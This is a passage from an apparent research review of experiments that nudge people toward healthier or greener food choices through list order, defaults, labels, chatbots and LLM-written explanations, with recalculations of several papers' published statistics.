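Shops and delivery apps have much longer lists, and experiments there have found larger effects. In the supermarket trial by Koutoukidis and colleagues, with 1,088 people analysed, listing the products with the least saturated fat first worked better than offering swaps. It raised the share of products with under 1.5 g of saturated fat per 100 g from 20% to 31% and cut the energy in the whole basket from about 14,500 to 12,400 kcal. Shoppers did not take significantly longer, buy significantly fewer items or pay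 more per 100 g. The shop did not announce the new order, but the researchers had told everyone, in one sentence of the consent information, that the study was about saturated fat. This may have made some shoppers more willing to choose products with less of it.

Bianchi, Luick and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of altering restaurant and menu option position on food selected*, tested the same idea on a simulated delivery app with 21 restaurants and 570 items, each in three portion sizes. They asked 9,003 British adults who used delivery apps to order a meal for themselves. The control group saw restaurants and dishes in random order and ordered 1,382 kcal on average. The other groups saw the lightest options first, in one of these ways:

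| What the app reordered | Difference in energy ordered | Price of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Dishes within each menu, by calories | 88 kcal less | Lower |
| Restaurants, by the average calories of their main dishes | 161 kcal less | Lower |
| Both restaurants and dishes, by calories | 209 kcal less | Lower |
| Both restaurants and dishes, by calories per pound spent | 117 kcal less | Higher |

The 209 kcal cut is 15% of the control group's order. The paper's figure is 17.8%, apparently because it divides by the nudged group's lower total. Reordering the restaurants had a larger effect than reordering the dishes, presumably because someone who has opened a burger restaurant's menu can only choose among its burgers. The effect of restaurant order was larger on phones than on computers, by 199 kcal when the app reordered only the restaurants. Phone users have to scroll further to see the same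 number of options, which fits the idea that people mostly choose from what they see first.

The price column matters because a delivery app is unlikely to adopt a sorting method that reduces its income. Sorting by calories per pound spent puts low-calorie but expensive dishes at the top. The resulting orders were still healthier than the control group's and also more expensive, which is good for the company but not obviously for the customer. Bianchi and colleagues also found that this version had a greater effect on people of higher socioeconomic position, so it could widen health inequalities.

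Both trials used a random order as the baseline. A real app may rank by popularity or paid placement, so the gain from a healthier ranking could be larger or smaller. Participants in Bianchi and colleagues' trial received no food and spent no money, and the trial measured energy and price, not satisfaction.

*Choice architecture promotes sustainable choices in online food-delivery apps* found a similar effect when a delivery menu listed the restaurants and dishes with the smallest carbon footprint first. People chose food that was lower in carbon and also healthier. For the average customer, this order worked better than carbon labels or a meat tax, both of which helped only people who already knew about the climate impact of food. The order may most influence people who choose quickly and without much thought, such as those who are already hungry.

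*Comparing the impact and mechanistic pathways of micro-environmental interventions*, an overview of reviews, looks at menu placement in general. Most of the studies it covers found positive effects, but the effects ranged from none to moderate. That range seems about right for recipe lists too.

### Making a recipe look saltier

Berge, Sjoen, Starke and Trattner (2021), in *Changing Salty Food Preferences with Visual and Textual Explanations*, showed 200 Americans a recipe search page with a small "taste map" next to each recipe. The map had a salty axis from 0 to 1, on which an average recipe scored 0.5 and one with 1.8 g of sodium or more per serving scored 1. Herbs such as oregano and rosemary can partly replace the taste of salt, so a cook who uses them can add less. One version of the page therefore presented recipes with garlic, oregano or rosemary as tasting saltier than their salt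 content suggests. It raised their score by 20% and added a sentence on how these ingredients enhance the flavour.

Participants rated how well each of 12 recipes satisfied their taste for salty food, on a scale from 1 to 7. The recipes with herbs or garlic averaged 4.33 on the ordinary page and 4.54 when shown with a higher score and a one-sentence explanation. The difference is statistically significant but small, at about 0.12 standard deviations. Ratings of the other recipes did not change. Berge and colleagues call their method a boost because people learn something about ingredients from the explanation, which makes it an explicit nudge rather than a silent change of presentation.

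The study does not show that the page would reduce anyone's salt intake. The researchers asked for ratings, not choices, and the recipes they promoted were no less salty than the rest, with both groups averaging 0.51 on the published sodium scores. Both versions of the page listed the saltiest-tasting recipes first. The 20% was a practical assumption rather than a measurement of how salty the dishes taste, so a cook who trusted the map might be disappointed and add salt. People gave higher ratings to recipes with a higher salt score, which suggests that the taste map made the herb recipes more appealing by making them look saltier. That could be useful if a site applied it to dishes that contain less salt.

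### Preselected dishes and invented approval

Jesse and colleagues recruited 293 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for money. They kept 157 after removing those who failed an attention check or took unusually long. Each participant chose three of five categories of food and then picked one recipe out of six in each. The control group saw plain lists. For the other group, the researchers added a different nudge in each category:

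- Vegetarian dishes had a coloured background behind one recipe.
- Pasta had one recipe already selected, so people could simply continue.
- Fish had a message above one recipe: "90% of other people liked this."
- Sandwiches had both the preselection and the message on the same recipe.
- Desserts had a warning, which appeared after people had made their choice.

In the first four categories, Jesse and colleagues always put the nudge on the second recipe in the list. They avoided the first because people pay more attention to it, which would have made the nudge's effect harder to isolate. The control group chose the second recipe 20.5% of the time, a little more than the 16.7% expected if people chose at random among the six.

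The approval figure did not come from real users. In a later experiment, where people saw the message several times, the researchers varied the figure at random between 90% and 94% to make it look more realistic.

More people chose the second recipe, the target sandwich, under every nudge, but only the combination of preselection and a message had a significant effect in the paper. It raised the share who chose the sandwich from 22.0% to 58.6%. With the other nudges, the share was 9 to 13 percentage points higher than the 22.0% baseline.

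### Recalculating the comparisons

The published statistics do not match the published counts. In the sandwich category, 34 of 58 people in the nudged group chose the target recipe, compared with 11 of 50 in the control group. The usual chi-squared test compares these counts with those we would expect if the nudge had no effect, which are about 24.2 and 20.8. It gives a statistic of 14.8 and a p-value of about 0.0001, but Jesse and colleagues report 5.25 and 0.02.

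The paper's figure comes out exactly if one enters each group's total where the number who did *not* choose the recipe should be, uses 59 people instead of 58, and applies a standard small-sample correction. The 59 also fits the 57.6% share given in the paper, which is 34 out of 59. So the mistake was probably in the input, and it made the evidence look weaker than it is. The table shows the same recalculation for every category, without the small-sample correction.

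| Nudge | Category | Chose the target with the nudge | Chose it without | Published p | Recalculated p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | Vegetarian | 14 of 52 (27%) | 8 of 44 (18%) | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Default | Pasta | 18 of 45 (40%) | 14 of 51 (27%) | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Social message | Fish | 10 of 43 (23%) | 5 of 40 (13%) | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Default and message | Sandwiches | 34 of 58 (59%) | 11 of 50 (22%) | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
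| Default and message, second experiment | Vegetarian | 15 of 27 (56%) | 8 of 44 (18%) | 0.042 | 0.001 |
| Default and message, second experiment | Sandwiches | 19 of 30 (63%) | 11 of 50 (22%) | 0.027 | 0.0002 |
| Default and message, second experiment | Pasta | 21 of 29 (72%) | 14 of 51 (27%) | 0.031 | 0.0001 |
| Default and message, second experiment | Fish | 18 of 35 (51%) | 5 of 40 (13%) | 0.015 | 0.0003 |

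The effects of the three simple nudges are still not statistically significant, but the recalculated p-values are much lower, and the groups were too small to rule out an effect. The default's effect, for example, could plausibly be anything from a fall of 6 percentage points to a rise of 31. With the three categories combined, 30% chose the target with a simple nudge and 20% without, just short of significance (p = 0.06). It would be fairer to conclude that highlighting, defaults and social messages probably have modest effects than that they fail.

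Other studies that Jesse and colleagues cite also have mixed results. In an online grocery shop, Berger and colleagues found that defaults worked but information about other shoppers' choices did not. *Explorations in Digital Nudging for Online Food Choices* (Jesse and Jannach, 2021), an earlier account of the same two experiments, compares their default with a much more effective one that Lee and colleagues tested in 2011. People in that study had to press buttons to see all the alternatives, so the default may have worked partly because choosing anything else took more effort.

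### The same nudge in every category

Each nudge appeared in only one category in the first experiment, so Jesse and colleagues could not tell whether the combination was especially effective or sandwiches were especially easy to promote. They therefore ran a second experiment, with 49 people after exclusions, and used the combination in all four categories. With the combination, 51% to 72% of people chose the target, depending on the category, compared with 13% to 27% in the control group.

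The two experiments can also be compared within the same food category. In pasta, 72% chose the target with both nudges and 40% with the default alone (p = 0.006 on a chi-squared test). In fish, 51% chose it with both nudges and 23% with the message alone (p = 0.01). These comparisons support the conclusion that the nudges work best together more strongly than the first experiment's contrast between sandwiches and other food does.

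The second experiment, however, had no control group, so Jesse and colleagues compared its 49 participants with the control group from the first. Participants were therefore not randomly assigned to see the nudges. The two groups had similar cooking skills and interest in healthy eating, but they could differ in other ways because they took part at different times. Differences in recruitment probably don't explain the result, since the sandwich category gave almost the same figure in both experiments (59% and 63%), and the first figure came from a randomised comparison. Jesse and Jannach also report that women chose the target more often than men in the second experiment (77% and 51%), but with only 12 women this could easily be chance, and the gap in the first experiment was much smaller (38% and 34%).

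Payment could have inflated the effect of the default. Participants earned one dollar for a task that took about 21 minutes on average, so they had a good reason to finish quickly by accepting whatever was already selected. People choosing their own dinner have more reason to choose carefully.

The larger problem for health is that the target was simply the second of six popular recipes. Jesse and colleagues did not choose it for its nutrition or report whether the nudged group's choices were healthier. The experiment shows that a default with a social message can steer people, but a restaurant could use the same method to sell more unhealthy food.

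We can only guess how much such steering could improve health. Suppose it promoted a typical healthy dish from the experiment by Starke and colleagues, and everyone who switched to that dish would otherwise have chosen a typical unhealthy one. Raising the dish's share by 37 percentage points would then improve the average FSA score by 0.37 × 3.7 = 1.4 points, nearly twice the effect of their altered pictures and health ranking together. But this assumes that a healthy dish is as easy to promote as any other, and Jesse and colleagues cite a study by Colby and colleagues in which restaurant customers sometimes avoided healthy defaults.

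### Time, satisfaction and confidence

Nudges might help people decide faster by making the choice easier. In the first experiment, people took 59.5 seconds per choice on average with the nudges that promoted a recipe, and 75.8 seconds in the control group. In the second experiment, they took 62.7 seconds. Both differences from the control group were significant overall, but the results for individual categories were inconsistent. The combined nudge cut the time for choosing a sandwich by 34% in the first experiment and by only 3% in the second, although the nudge and the recipes were practically the same. Faster choices also aren't necessarily better, because people who accept the default may have read less.

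After each choice, participants answered six questions on a seven-point scale, including how difficult the choice was, how satisfied they were with it and how confident they were that it was the best one. Satisfaction and difficulty did not differ significantly between the groups. Confidence was higher in the second experiment than in the control group (5.93 versus 5.51), but this was the only significant result among about a dozen comparisons, and one in twenty would be significant by chance.

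Jesse and colleagues did not run equivalence tests, so their evidence does not fully support their conclusion that designers can use these nudges without concern about satisfaction. If satisfaction varied about as much as confidence did, with a standard deviation of around 1.2, a comparison of groups of 78 and 79 people could rule out only drops of about 0.3 points or more, even if the two averages were identical. The second experiment was even smaller.

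Participants also explained each choice in their own words. Nobody in the control group mentioned a recommendation. In the second experiment, participants mentioned one in 8% of their explanations, although they chose the recommended recipe about 60% of the time. Most people who followed the nudge gave another reason, such as the taste or the ingredients. They may have been unaware of its influence, or they may have liked the recipe anyway.

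### Warnings after the choice

The dessert warning was the only nudge in these experiments related to health. Participants who clicked on a dessert saw a message that it contained alcohol or a high number of calories, and could then change their choice. In the first experiment, 17 of 39 people switched, and in the second, about 37% did. About three quarters of those who switched in the first experiment, or roughly a third of all 39, moved to a dessert with fewer calories or no alcohol.

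That respect might not be the most important one. Jesse and Jannach explain that all the desserts either were high in calories or contained alcohol, so the study would have counted switching from a tiramisu with rum to a larger, richer cheesecake as a success. The study also didn't compare the message with a neutral one, such as asking people if they were sure. Some might have reconsidered whatever the message said.

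People who saw the warning took 13% to 15% longer than the control group, although neither increase was significant. Unlike a preselected recipe, the warning prompts people to reconsider a choice they have already made, much as a food swap does. Participants changed their minds more often than shoppers accepted swaps in the supermarket trials, but changing a dessert in a survey costs nothing, and they could pick any of the other five.

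## Do labels and explanations do better than nudges that say nothing about health?

Unlike the other nudges in that experiment, the dessert warning gave people health information. Labels and written explanations also do this, but while people are still choosing. They might work better than reordering the dishes or using a better photograph because they give people a reason to pick the healthier dish, or they might work worse because people have to read the information, understand it and care about it. In recipe experiments so far, traffic-light labels have improved the FSA score of the chosen dish by about 0.7 points, similar to the gain from the implicit nudges in recipe search.

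### Labels on personalised lists

In the largest experiment, *Nudging Towards Health?*, 600 people chose from recipe lists that had multiple traffic light labels, Nutri-Scores or no labels. People chose healthier recipes when the list was not personalised. The labels made choosing easier for people with personalised lists, perhaps because dishes that all suit one person's tastes are hard to tell apart and a label can help them decide.

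Easier choices are not necessarily healthier. El Majjodi and colleagues (2025) cite this experiment once as evidence that labels encourage healthier choices and once as evidence that traffic-light labels made choices less healthy on personalised lists. The experiment's own abstract mentions neither effect, so the labels probably had little effect on how healthy people's choices were.

Starke, El Majjodi and Trattner (2022), in *Boosting Health?*, tested whether labels work better if people first learn to read them. They used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, to recruit 244 people in Britain, where the traffic-light label is common on packaging. Half read a page that explained the colours and advised them to eat food with red lights less often, then chose from ten personalised recipes with labels. The other half chose from ten personalised recipes without the page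 or the labels. Every list had five recipes with an FSA score of 8 or lower and five with a score of 9 or higher.

The recipes people chose averaged 7.98 with the lesson and labels and 8.65 without them. This improvement of 0.67 points is a little under half a standard deviation and is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). It did not depend on how much people said they cared about health, but the questionnaire measuring this was unreliable (Cronbach's alpha = 0.37).

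Satisfaction was 0.13 standard deviations higher with the lesson and labels, but the difference was not significant. That figure adjusts for how difficult people found the choice, how much effort the system took and how healthy the chosen dish was. Removing these adjustments, using the paper's other figures, gives a difference of about 0.06 (90% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.27). A substantial loss of satisfaction is therefore unlikely, although Starke and colleagues did not run an equivalence test.

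Because the same people got both the lesson and the labels, the experiment can't separate their effects. It would have needed a third group with labels but no lesson. The lesson also made it fairly obvious what the researchers hoped people would choose. A boost is supposed to teach a lasting skill, but nobody tested whether participants would choose better once the labels were gone.

### Labels without the lesson

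In a 2023 experiment, El Majjodi and colleagues did not give participants the lesson. They recruited 360 people and analysed 306, after removing those who gave every question the same answer, finished in under two minutes or entered impossible details, such as a weight of 15 kg. Participants chose from ten personalised recipes with no label, a traffic-light label or a full nutrition table like those on food packets.

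The chosen recipes had an average FSA score of 7.64 without a label, 7.17 with the traffic lights and 7.70 with the full table. The differences were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055), and El Majjodi and colleagues concluded that such labels could not make choices healthier on personalised lists.

That conclusion is too firm for the data. The traffic lights improved the average by 0.47 points, and with about 102 people per group the 95% confidence interval runs from a worsening of 0.1 to an improvement of 1.0. This includes the 0.67 points from the study with the lesson, so the two experiments do not contradict each other. The result for the full table is clearer, since its average was almost the same as with no label. Someone who reads in the table that a dish has 15 g of fat still has to know whether that is a lot, which the colours show.

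People may need some background knowledge even to use the colours. El Majjodi and colleagues found that labels made people who said they knew little about healthy eating less satisfied with their choice, and people who said they knew more about it more satisfied. In their model, the label changes satisfaction by −1.41 + 0.55 × knowledge. If knowledge is on the questionnaire's scale from 1 to 5, the effect turns from negative to positive at about 2.6.

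The −1.41 is the predicted effect for someone with a knowledge score of zero, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1. It is therefore not evidence that labels lowered satisfaction on average, as the paper interprets it. The paper's chart of satisfaction by group spans only a few tenths of a standard deviation, so any average loss must be much smaller than 1.41. The result is still a warning for designers, because people who know little about food are among those a health label is meant to help. They may have felt judged by the red lights, or uneasy about a dish they would otherwise have enjoyed.

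### How much personalisation matters

The way a system personalises its list can affect how healthy people's choices are as much as a label does. In the 2023 experiment, half of the participants picked a favourite from ten random recipes, and a content-based system found recipes with similar ingredients. The others filled in a form about their weight, eating goals, sleep, mood, exercise and cooking experience, and a knowledge-based system scored recipes by how well they fit the answers. People who filled in the form chose recipes that averaged 7.14 on the FSA score, against 7.85 for the others. The 0.71-point difference was statistically significant and larger than the effect of the traffic lights in the same experiment.

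El Majjodi and colleagues suggest that filling in the form made people think about their needs. A simpler explanation is that the form led the system to recommend healthier recipes, because its rules favour low-fat dishes for some users, whereas the content-based system could only recommend more of what people already liked. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how healthy each recommended list was, as well as how healthy the chosen recipes were.

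Asking people about their needs does not always help. In *Boosting Health?*, one group stated the calories, cooking time and number of ingredients they wanted, while another rated ten recipes for a collaborative filtering system. Those who stated their requirements chose slightly less healthy recipes (8.39 against 8.23, not significant). They were also clearly less satisfied, by about half a standard deviation, far more than any effect of the labels on satisfaction in that study. A poor method of personalisation could therefore lower satisfaction more than a health label would.

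### Health cues of other kinds

*Investigating Health-Aware Smart-Nudging with Machine Learning* (Khan, Muhammad and colleagues, 2021) tested three new designs on a recipe site. The first was a slider from 0 to 8 that showed how many of the World Health Organization's nutrient goals a recipe met, including one for cholesterol. The second was a disc that combined the four traffic-light nutrients into one colour, with brown for the least healthy recipes. The third recommended a portion size based on the type of dish and the person's weight and activity.

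The abstract reports 96 participants, but the analysis covers 72 because Khan and colleagues kept only as many people as they needed to use each of the 24 possible orders of the four pages equally often. Everyone saw seven personalised recipes with each cue and seven with none, rated all 28 and pinned one recipe per page that they intended to cook. Without a cue, 53% of the pinned recipes met at least four of the eight goals, compared with 72% with the coloured disc, 76% with the slider and 85% with the portion advice. The share of people who first clicked on one of these healthier recipes rose from 35% to about 70%.

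These are large effects, but other results suggest that people were not just choosing what they wanted to eat. Without a cue, a recipe's healthiness was almost unrelated to how highly people ranked it (a correlation of 0.07). With the cues, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.77, which would mean that healthiness accounted for at least half of the variation in how much people liked the dishes. It seems more likely that many participants, seeing a prominent health score next to the stars, rated how healthy the dish was or gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted. They had also seen pages with and without cues, so they could easily guess the study's purpose.

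In the study's section on satisfaction, participants rated how helpful, understandable and persuasive each "guideline" was, and whether they would use it for longer. These ratings do not show whether people were happy with their recipes. Participants also had to rate the page without a cue, even though it had no guideline, and 72% called it "very poor" for finding healthy recipes.

People rated the coloured disc the most persuasive cue, but the portion advice had the largest effect on the recipes they pinned. About 65% called the disc strongly or very strongly persuasive, compared with 40% for the portion advice.

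### Comparing two dishes in words

A written justification can point out a difference that people might miss in a row of numbers. In one experiment, researchers offered 502 Americans three pairs of Italian recipes (first courses, main courses and desserts). Each pair had a popular recipe and a healthier one that software had matched to the person's profile, and people could choose either or neither. Some saw no justification, some saw a separate one for each recipe, and some saw a sentence comparing the two, for instance on fat content or the health risks of too much sugar.

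Without a justification, people chose the healthier recipe 38% of the time. Justifying each recipe separately raised this to 43%, which was not a significant increase, while comparing the two recipes raised it to 51%. The analysis somewhat overstates the certainty of these results because it treats each person's three choices as if they came from three people, but the 13-percentage-point gain from comparisons is fairly large. Comparisons of nutrients and of health risks worked best. Unexpectedly, even pointing out that the healthier dish was less popular helped.

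In a second experiment, 504 people chose from each pair of dishes without help, then saw the same pair with a comparison and chose again. More of them chose the healthier dish the second time for first courses, but not for main courses or desserts. Comparing the health benefits of the desserts made people less likely to choose the healthier one. No group saw the pairs twice without a comparison, so some people may have changed their minds just because they had another look.

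Neither experiment measured satisfaction, but the second asked people for the reasons behind their choices. Before seeing the justifications, people who cared most about taste were less likely to pick the healthier first course or dessert. Afterwards, caring about taste no longer predicted which dish they picked. The justifications may have led people to give health more weight than taste, and people who do that on a recipe site might regret their choice when they eat the meal.

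### Explanations from a language model

A language model can write a different explanation for every user and recipe. El Majjodi and colleagues tested this in a 2025 experiment with 240 people, using GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each participant filled in a profile like the one in the 2023 study, and the same knowledge-based system picked six recipes, half of them healthy, from 3,000 main dishes on Allrecipes. Besides the baseline group, there were three groups, which saw either traffic-light labels, a three-line explanation of each recipe, or six hashtags per recipe, such as #LowCalorie.

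The researchers gave the model the recipe's title, FSA score, calories, fat and protein, along with the person's weight category, eating goal, sleep, mood and exercise. They asked it to convince that person to cook the recipe if it was healthy, and not to cook it if it was less healthy. The resulting texts are therefore closer to sales pitches than to explanations of why the system picked a dish, and half of them argue against the site's own recommendations, which a commercial site would be unlikely to publish.

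All three nudges made choices healthier than in the group without a nudge:

| Nudge | Change in FSA score of chosen recipe | Effect on understanding | Usability, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-light label | 1.1 lower | 0.29 | 4.08 |
| Explanation | 1.2 lower | 0.20 | 3.79 |
| Hashtags | 0.7 lower | Not significant | 3.18 |

The differences among the three nudges were not significant. With 60 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one point or more, so hashtags may well be less effective than labels or explanations. People also found the hashtags significantly less useful for judging and choosing recipes. The experiment suggests that a personalised explanation has no large advantage over a standard label, which costs less and carries no risk of made-up claims.

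### Do explanations please people?

El Majjodi and colleagues argue that labels and explanations make people more satisfied by helping them understand the recipes. This indirect effect is 0.16 for labels, as calculated earlier, and about 0.11 for explanations by the same method.

Only the effect for labels was statistically significant. The paper's discussion section also attributes higher satisfaction to the explanations, but its own test does not support this. Even the link between explanations and understanding is uncertain, because the estimate of 0.195 is 1.9 times its standard error of 0.103, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

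The measure of "understanding" combines two statements, and the one with the higher loading is "I understood the healthiness of each recipe". Labels show how healthy a recipe is, so it is not surprising that people who saw them agreed more. The final model has no direct path from any of the nudges to satisfaction, because El Majjodi and colleagues removed the paths that were not significant. The experiment therefore gives no sign that the nudges lowered satisfaction, but groups of 60 are too small to rule out a modest loss.

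### A dish for gaining and losing weight

The paper's sample explanation describes a 142 kcal plate of collard greens as perfect for maintaining a healthy weight, and as ideal both for people with a higher BMI (body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height) and for people who want to gain weight. A light vegetable dish is a poor way to gain weight. The model seems to have listed facts from the person's profile as selling points, whether or not they made sense together.

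The recommender may be part of the problem. The 2023 paper's table of rules for this system pairs the goal of losing weight with higher-calorie recipes, and the goal of gaining weight with recipes lower in calories and fat. This could be a misprint. But if the software worked that way, it would recommend collard greens to someone who wanted to gain weight, and the language model would have to justify the choice.

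The sample label for the same dish also has an error, since it lists more saturated fat (4.60 g) than total fat (2.6 g). The fish tacos in the two earlier papers also have 4.60 g of saturated fat, so the number is probably left over from an old illustration. Participants may have seen correct labels, but the paper does not describe checking the labels or explanations for accuracy.

A newer model would probably avoid such an obvious contradiction, but no published experiment seems to have repeated the recipe test with one. The closest is *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, from July 2026, which is about the environment rather than health. Its 529 participants chose an instant coffee or a hotel from four options that matched their stated preferences, two of which were more sustainable. People and a language model checked the explanations before the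 experiment.

Some participants saw explanations that covered only their own preferences. For others, the two greener options also had a badge, and their explanations included a fact about sustainability, such as recyclable packaging. These additions improved people's ratings of the explanations but did not change what they chose. When the model instead framed the same fact persuasively, 69% chose a greener option, and when it mentioned what most other people do, 67% did. Both shares were significantly higher than with explanations about preferences alone, and choice satisfaction did not fall.

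This fits the recipe results. The explanations in the 2025 experiment were also persuasive rather than neutral. A traffic-light label states the amount of each nutrient and rates it, and it warns people about some dishes, whereas the green badge only marked others as good choices. The plain nutrition table, which comes closest to the neutral statements about sustainability, did not make choices healthier either.

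### Recommenders that chat

Explanations seem most natural in a conversation, where people would expect reasons. Pecune, Callebert and Marsella (2022), in *Designing Persuasive Food Conversational Recommender Systems With Nudging and Socially-Aware Conversational Strategies*, built Cora, a chatbot that asks about diet, ingredients and cooking time and then recommends recipes. In their first experiment, with 106 people, one version of Cora made small talk and offered its "own" opinions. People rated this version and its conversation better than a strictly businesslike one, but they were not significantly more inclined to cook the recipes.

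The second experiment, with 289 people, was about health. Cora recommended a healthy recipe alone, with the recipe that best matched the person's preferences, or with both that recipe and a decoy. The decoy was meant to make the healthy recipe look good by being less healthy and a worse match for the person's preferences. In half of the conversations, Cora also explained its suggestions, for example by saying that one dish was the best match but another had less fat and sugar.

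Across all versions, 47% of people accepted the healthy recipe. The share was higher with explanations, but not significantly (p = 0.24). Every version already marked each recipe's health score in green, orange or red, so the experiment tested whether explanations add anything to a label, and found no clear sign that they do.

The explanations did increase people's satisfaction with Cora's recommended recipes and their trust in them, and people found the system more useful and easier to use. The gain in satisfaction was about a quarter of a standard deviation (p = 0.04). Pecune and colleagues tested eight such questions without adjusting for the number of tests, so one or two of the results could be due to chance, but all four significant effects of explanations were improvements.

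The decoy was less successful. People found Cora more useful when it offered three recipes instead of one, but some complained about the decoy itself, including a vegetarian who got a bacon recipe. Explaining why the decoy was worse also revealed its purpose.

Pecune and colleagues conclude that Cora persuaded people to accept healthier food than usual. The recipes participants accepted averaged 7.85 on the FSA score, where lower is healthier, compared with 8.52 for the recipes they had picked earlier to show their tastes. But a third of the participants were offered only a recipe that the software had selected for being healthier, so part of the improvement comes from the selection. The study did not include a version of Cora that ignored health.

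### Why labels seem to work only sometimes

Results can be compared across the three experiments that tested traffic-light labels against no label and reported FSA scores for the chosen recipes. The confidence intervals were calculated from the published averages, standard deviations and standard errors.

| | *Boosting Health?* (2022) | Food knowledge (2023) | Language model (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
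| People with or without the label | 244 | About 204 | 120 |
| Recipes to choose from | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| FSA score of a "healthy" recipe | 8 or lower | 8 or lower | 6 or lower |
| Lesson on the label | Yes | No | No |
| Improvement in FSA score | 0.67 | 0.47 | 1.12 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.28 to 1.06 | −0.08 to 1.02 | 0.39 to 1.86 |

Chance alone could explain the differences between the estimates. If every study had the same true effect, estimates at least this far apart would occur about 38% of the time. The average effect, with more weight given to the more precise estimates, is 0.69 points (confidence interval 0.39 to 0.98). This probably overstates the effect a little, because it leaves out the 600-person experiment, in which labels apparently made choices easier but not healthier.

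All three lists in the table were personalised, and the gains were still worthwhile. This counts against a popular explanation for weak results, that a label has less room to change users' minds when every dish already suits them. The lesson does not explain the pattern either, since the largest improvement came from a study without a lesson.

The choice of recipes probably matters more. In the 2025 experiment, a recipe had to score 6 or lower to count as healthy, so switching from a less healthy dish to a healthy one probably improved the score by more points. The labels were also easier to compare because there were only six recipes.

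A label's effect also depends on how many of the listed recipes are healthy. Suppose people like all the dishes on a list equally, and a label makes them twice as likely to pick each healthy dish as each unhealthy one. If five of ten dishes are healthy, the label raises the share of people choosing a healthy dish from 50% to 67%. If only one is healthy, the share rises from 10% to 18%, about half the gain. At least two of these experiments used lists that were half healthy, which is close to the best case for a label. On a real site, where healthy recipes are scarcer, the same label would probably achieve less unless the site also recommended more healthy dishes.

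### Are explicit nudges better than implicit ones?

The available figures do not show that either kind of nudge is better. In the recipe search experiment with altered photographs, the health ranking and the pictures each improved the average FSA score by nearly half a point, and together they improved it by about 0.8. Labels improved it by about 0.7. The comparison is rough because people in the search experiment looked for a type of dish and saw the same eight recipes as everyone else, while people in the label experiments got personalised lists.

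Trials that tested both kinds of nudge on the same sort of shopper are more informative, and in two of them the implicit nudge worked better. In the supermarket trial by Koutoukidis and colleagues, reordering the products cut saturated fat more than offering swaps did. In the delivery app experiment on carbon footprints, reordering the menu worked better than labels for the average customer. However, grocery and takeaway lists are much longer than those in the recipe experiments, and people may never reach the label on a healthy item near the bottom.

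The two kinds of nudge differ little in their effect on satisfaction. The data on ranking and photographs make a drop of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation unlikely, as do the data from the study that combined labels with a lesson. But in the 2023 experiment, labels lowered satisfaction among people who knew little about food, whereas people need no knowledge of food to use a health ranking.

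## Do the effects last, and do they hold for real meals?

A label may stop working once people have seen it ten times, and people who choose a healthier recipe on a screen may then cook something else. Almost all of the recipe experiments recorded one choice by a person who was not about to cook, pay or eat, so they could not detect either problem. In the food swap trial by Grummon and colleagues, people came back for two nudged visits a week apart, but the shop was simulated. A few studies followed people for longer or recorded what they actually bought.

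### Three lunches in a row

In *Beyond one-shot nudges*, Preiner, Peer and Lotan (2026) asked 154 adults in Israel to order lunch on a mock delivery site on three consecutive days, between noon and 2 p.m. Participants earned 10 shekels a day and received no food. Each order was a main dish, a side dish and a drink, with no price differences between the options. Every item scored from 1 (unhealthy) to 4 (healthy), so a lunch could score from 3 to 12.

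The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. The feedback group saw what share of their basket was healthy each time they added or removed an item. The assortment group got a menu in which two thirds of the main and side dishes were healthy, compared with one third on the ordinary menu. A third group got both nudges, and the control group got neither of these. But every menu labeled the healthy items "Good For You", so even the control group got an explicit nudge.

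On the first day, only the group with both nudges ordered significantly healthier lunches than the control group, by half a standard deviation. On the second day, health scores rose in all four groups. On the third, they fell by 12.7% in the control group and 7.1% in the feedback group. They rose by 2.8% with the healthier assortment and by 5.2% with both nudges. The group with both nudges ended 24% above the control group.

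Preiner and colleagues conclude that combining both nudges helps to sustain healthier choices, but the evidence is thin. The overall test of whether the groups changed differently over the three days was not significant (p = 0.16), so the conclusion depends on a single term in the statistical model (p = 0.037). The published percentages also imply that the lead of the group with both nudges over the control group shrank to about 3% on day two. Most of the lead on day three comes from a drop in the control group that was not quite significant (p = 0.053). With about 38 people per group, a lead that nearly disappears and then returns could easily be noise.

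The healthier assortment produced nearly all of the improvement. Over the three days it raised the lunch score by 1.07 points on its own and by 1.12 points combined with feedback, while feedback alone added a non-significant 0.29. Someone picking mains at random would also gain one point when the share of healthy mains rises from one third to two thirds, so the gain reflects the healthier selection. It should last as long as the menu does, because it doesn't depend on people noticing anything. On a real app, though, people who want a burger could order elsewhere.

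The participants also made unusually healthy choices. In the control group, 67% chose a healthy main dish on day two and 58% on day three, although only a third of the mains on their menu were healthy. In the recipe experiments, people tended to prefer the less healthy dishes. Perhaps the labels had a strong effect, or people ordered what they thought a researcher would like to see. The study recorded mood and hunger after each order, but not satisfaction with the lunch.

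### Seven weeks in a company restaurant

*An Explanation Interface for Healthy Food Recommendations in a Real-Life Workplace Deployment* (2025) tested a recommender in a much more realistic setting, a mobile app for ordering meals. After trials at two other companies, the app ran for seven weeks in early 2022 at the restaurant of Janssen Pharmaceuticals. It ranked the 10 to 20 meals on the day's menu by a score based 65% on how well a meal fitted the person's nutritional needs, 25% on its similarity to meals they had ordered or liked, and 10% on its popularity among similar users. Each meal had a Nutri-Score, and a "why" button showed how the three factors had affected the recommendation.

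Of 176 employees who expressed interest, 136 filled in a questionnaire about their diet and ordered at least twice, and 41 finished. The paper reports a drop-out rate of 77%, counted from the 176. Among the 136 who used the app, it was 70%. Together they placed 1,031 orders, or about one per person per week. Pandemic restrictions kept many employees at home, so some orders were simulated, but the researchers saw no difference between real and simulated orders among the people who finished.

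Of the 41 participants, 36 found the explanations clear and 32 understood why the app recommended a meal. But only 24 liked the recommended meals, and only 22 felt that the recommendations matched their preferences. Several complained of monotony. Someone whose diet lacks fibre, for example, needs more of it every day, so the app kept recommending similar dishes. Filters for allergies and lifestyle narrowed the choice further.

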